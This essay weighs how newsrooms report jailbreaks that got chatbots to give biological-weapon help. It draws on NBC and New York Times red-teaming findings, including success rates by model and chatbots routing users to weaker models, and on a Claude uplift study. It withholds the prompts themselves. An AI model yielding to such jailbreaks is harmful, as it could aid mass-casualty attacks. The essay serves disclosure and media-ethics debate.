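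Ethics AdviceLine for Journalists suggests that editors who hold sensitive documents ask whether the public has a compelling reason to know, whether anyone has verified the contents, and how the newsroom could reduce the harm from publishing them. Editors should also ask whether they are acting on their own judgement or under competitive pressure. That question is useful in reporting jailbreaks because the most frightening detail in a transcript is likely to attract the most readers and may also be the most hazardous.

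NBC News told readers it was withholding its prompt because OpenAI apparently hadn't fixed the problem. That reason will always apply to the open-weight models. NBC did outline the order of the messages it had sent, which helps an attacker slightly and is of almost no use to ordinary readers.

At Relman's request, The New York Times left out the pathogen's name and other details of the plan he had received. It still described several other ideas in a few words each, including ways of spreading an agent. None of these amounts to instructions, but they are what Bostrom calls idea hazards. Concrete examples can make a claim believable and give companies something definite to answer, but a general description of each answer's subject, with the reviewers' verdict, would have achieved most of that.

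Other outlets also repeat what a newsroom prints, often without the caveats. In its summary of the Journal's investigation, Herald Business retells an old way of getting around ChatGPT's rules clearly enough for readers to see how it worked. That trick is probably harmless by now, but a new one would not be, and the newsroom that first printed it could do nothing about the copies.

### The hydrogen bomb article

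In 1979 the US government went to court to stop The Progressive, a left-wing monthly, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The magazine had commissioned the journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland used public sources, but the Department of Energy considered this irrelevant because US law treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it was created.

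The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) records that Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March, after hearing both sides, and that an injunction followed. The magazine accepted that press freedom has limits but argued that its article would not cause the "immediate, direct, and irreparable harm" that could justify stopping publication. Justice Potter Stewart had used a very similar test in 1971, when the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the classified Pentagon Papers.

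The courts never settled the question. While *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) was on appeal, other people independently published similar information, and the government gave up. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case on 1 October, and the magazine ran the article on its November cover.

The case was about whether a government could forbid publication, so it is a poor guide to whether a newsroom should print a jailbreak prompt. NBC and the Times made their own decisions. A closer parallel came in 1950, when the Atomic Energy Commission asked Scientific American not to publish a physicist's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine reluctantly agreed to make changes and burned 3,000 copies it had already printed.

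Anyone can paste a jailbreak prompt into a chatbot, whereas few readers of The Progressive could have used its explanation of a hydrogen bomb, since building one takes the resources of a state. A court might therefore more readily see the harm from a prompt as immediate, although an attacker would still need materials and skill to use most of the chatbot's answers.

The case is more useful for thinking about what happens when public facts are combined. Morland's defenders could argue that each fact was already available, and the government could reply that nobody had put them together. The same dispute arises when a chatbot assembles scattered information into a plan.

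It also shows that access to secrets can restrict what a journalist may publish. Morland and the editors refused security clearances because they would have had to sign non-disclosure agreements that limited what they could write. They therefore missed the closed hearing in their own case, and their lawyers, who accepted clearances, could not tell them what happened. Relman accepted a similar condition to test an unreleased chatbot, and he can't tell the public which one it was. A journalist who gets controlled access to jailbreak transcripts should keep the right to publish conclusions, as an outside evaluator should.

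### Evidence from suicide reporting

Nobody has measured whether news reports about jailbreaks lead to attacks. Researchers have studied a similar question about suicide for decades. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, a review in the medical journal BMJ, combined studies that compared the number of suicides before and after news coverage. Their main analyses used 20 studies:

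| Type of coverage | Change in suicides | 95% range | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a celebrity by suicide | 13% more suicides in total | 8% to 18% | 14 |
| The same, with the method reported | 30% more deaths by that method | 18% to 44% | 11 |
| Suicide in general, for each extra article | No clear change | 0.3% fewer to 0.8% more | 5 |

These results support the advice to leave out the method, but they don't prove that naming it causes the additional deaths. The 30% figure compares deaths by one method before and after the coverage, rather than deaths after reports that named the method and reports that left it out. The results also varied widely between studies, and the reviewers found signs that studies that found no effect were less likely to be published. Half of the studies of general coverage followed people for a day or less, so they could have missed a slower effect.

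The World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention advise journalists reporting on suicide to leave out the method and location, avoid giving the story undue prominence, and tell readers where to find help. Such guidelines are usually not binding, but *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) found that stories were 33% more likely to leave out the method after they appeared. Only three studies had measured suicides, too few to establish whether the guidelines save lives.

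A jailbreak report differs from the reports in the BMJ review because it may reveal a method readers didn't know about. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues excluded studies of newly emerging methods, so their 30% figure is for methods that were already fairly common. *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism* cites more relevant evidence from interviews with people who had survived a suicide attempt by a newly emerging method. Nearly all of them had learned about the method from vivid press reports.

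In other ways the comparison is weak. Suicide is common enough for researchers to detect a change within weeks, whereas the Times counts only a few dozen biological attacks worldwide since 1970, most of them small. A person in crisis may act quickly with whatever is at hand, but someone planning a biological attack needs time, materials and skill. Coverage of a celebrity's death may also affect people because they identify with the celebrity, and a story about a chatbot has nothing comparable. So the suicide research supports keeping the method out of a jailbreak story, but nobody can use its percentages to estimate how many attacks a story might cause.

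### Advertising a route to attackers

Esvelt and other scientists interviewed for a New York Times article feared that such articles could give attackers a road map. They took part because they hoped public scrutiny would push companies to make their products safer.

Organised groups probably learn little from reading just that chatbots can fail. The Decoder mentions a recent study that found terrorist groups already use every major chatbot and jailbreak them if they need to. A lone amateur may know less and could get the idea from a headline.

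NBC's success rates are more useful to an attacker than the general warning, because they show which models to try. An attacker who also learns that a simple prompt worked has reason to test the thousands of public jailbreaks on those models. This risk is real, but customers and businesses needed the same names to choose a safer product, and if NBC had written only "some OpenAI models", it would have cast doubt on GPT-5, which had refused every time. On balance, NBC was right to name the models and withhold the prompt.

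### Plausible text and interested sources

Companies often reply to such reports that the information was already public. That argument is weaker when a chatbot has selected and corrected it for the user. Sanderford's objection is better, because a fluent answer can impress a reporter and still be useless in a laboratory.

Expert reviewers reduce this risk but can't remove it, since they judge how an answer reads. Comparing people with and without the chatbot is more informative. NBC News describes a comparison that Anthropic commissioned in 2025, in which two groups of eight to ten people without scientific experience had two days to plan how to make or acquire a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other could also use Claude Opus 4. Neither produced a plan that would clearly have caused mass casualties, but the group with Claude did better. The groups were small,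 and the study measured plans rather than laboratory work.

A newsroom can't easily run such a trial, but it could give its reviewers an unlabeled mix of chatbot answers and ordinary search results on the same subjects and ask how useful each would be to an attacker. If the reviewers rated both about the same, the story would be more about a broken rule than a new danger.

Evidence from real cases is rare and hard to interpret. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor whom they accused of plotting a toxin attack for the Islamic State group. An investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, the information he sought was already available online. The case doesn't show that the chatbot's help made any difference.

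Many of the people who can judge these outputs also have an interest in the story. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright and disclosed the lawsuit in its article. Esvelt has consulted for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Relman worked for the company whose product he described. Two people NBC quoted, from the nonprofits AI Now and CivAI, want more outside scrutiny of AI companies. The companies have at least as strong an interest in calling an answer harmless, and Google relied on its own biologists to do so.

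Excluding everyone with a connection to the industry would leave few qualified reviewers, since the companies hire many of the best. Newsrooms can disclose the connections and include at least one reviewer who has none. Disclosure doesn't work for anonymous sources, such as the scientist who gave the Times the virus instructions and feared professional reprisals. Readers can't weigh the interests of someone they can't identify, so the newsroom has to investigate those interests for them.

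### What silence would cost

If journalists ignored hazardous outputs, the public would depend more on what companies choose to disclose. Sarah Meyers West of AI Now told NBC News that companies "can't be left to do their own homework". OpenAI said that o4-mini had passed its "most rigorous safety program" before release, but NBC's prompt worked on that model 93% of the time.

Like journalists, FAR.AI, the GAO and the UK's AI Security Institute provide an outside check on AI models by testing them. But testers often concentrate on a company's best model. NBC and the Times both found that a chatbot could switch users from a well-defended model to a less protected one, which a test of the best model alone may not show.

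The Journal's findings would have been even harder for a tester to obtain. According to The Decoder's account, OpenAI rated GPT-5 high-risk in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. That concern is legitimate, but the public can't debate how OpenAI weighed it against the danger without knowing about the tradeoff.

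Scientists can also warn officials in private. In 2023 Esvelt got ChatGPT to explain how to assemble a dangerous pathogen, and a colleague took the unassembled ingredients to a White House meeting. This showed officials the danger without publishing the instructions, but *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* warns against physical demonstrations. Nearly three years later, The New York Times used a standard jailbreak to get ChatGPT to discuss details of the same virus, so the private warning had evidently not led to a lasting fix.

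There is little evidence that publicity works better. According to the AI Incident Database, NBC's findings prompted OpenAI to promise further measures, but the reply NBC printed describes only work OpenAI was already doing. Google told the Times that its newest models refuse the more serious requests, but did not attribute this to the investigation. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days, according to CybersecAsia. Its sponsors introduced it in June 2026, a month before the Journal's story.

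Newsrooms could collect better evidence themselves. For example, NBC could run the same prompt on OpenAI's current models and publish the new rates next to the old ones. Readers could then see whether the company had fixed the problem, and NBC still would not have to print the prompt.
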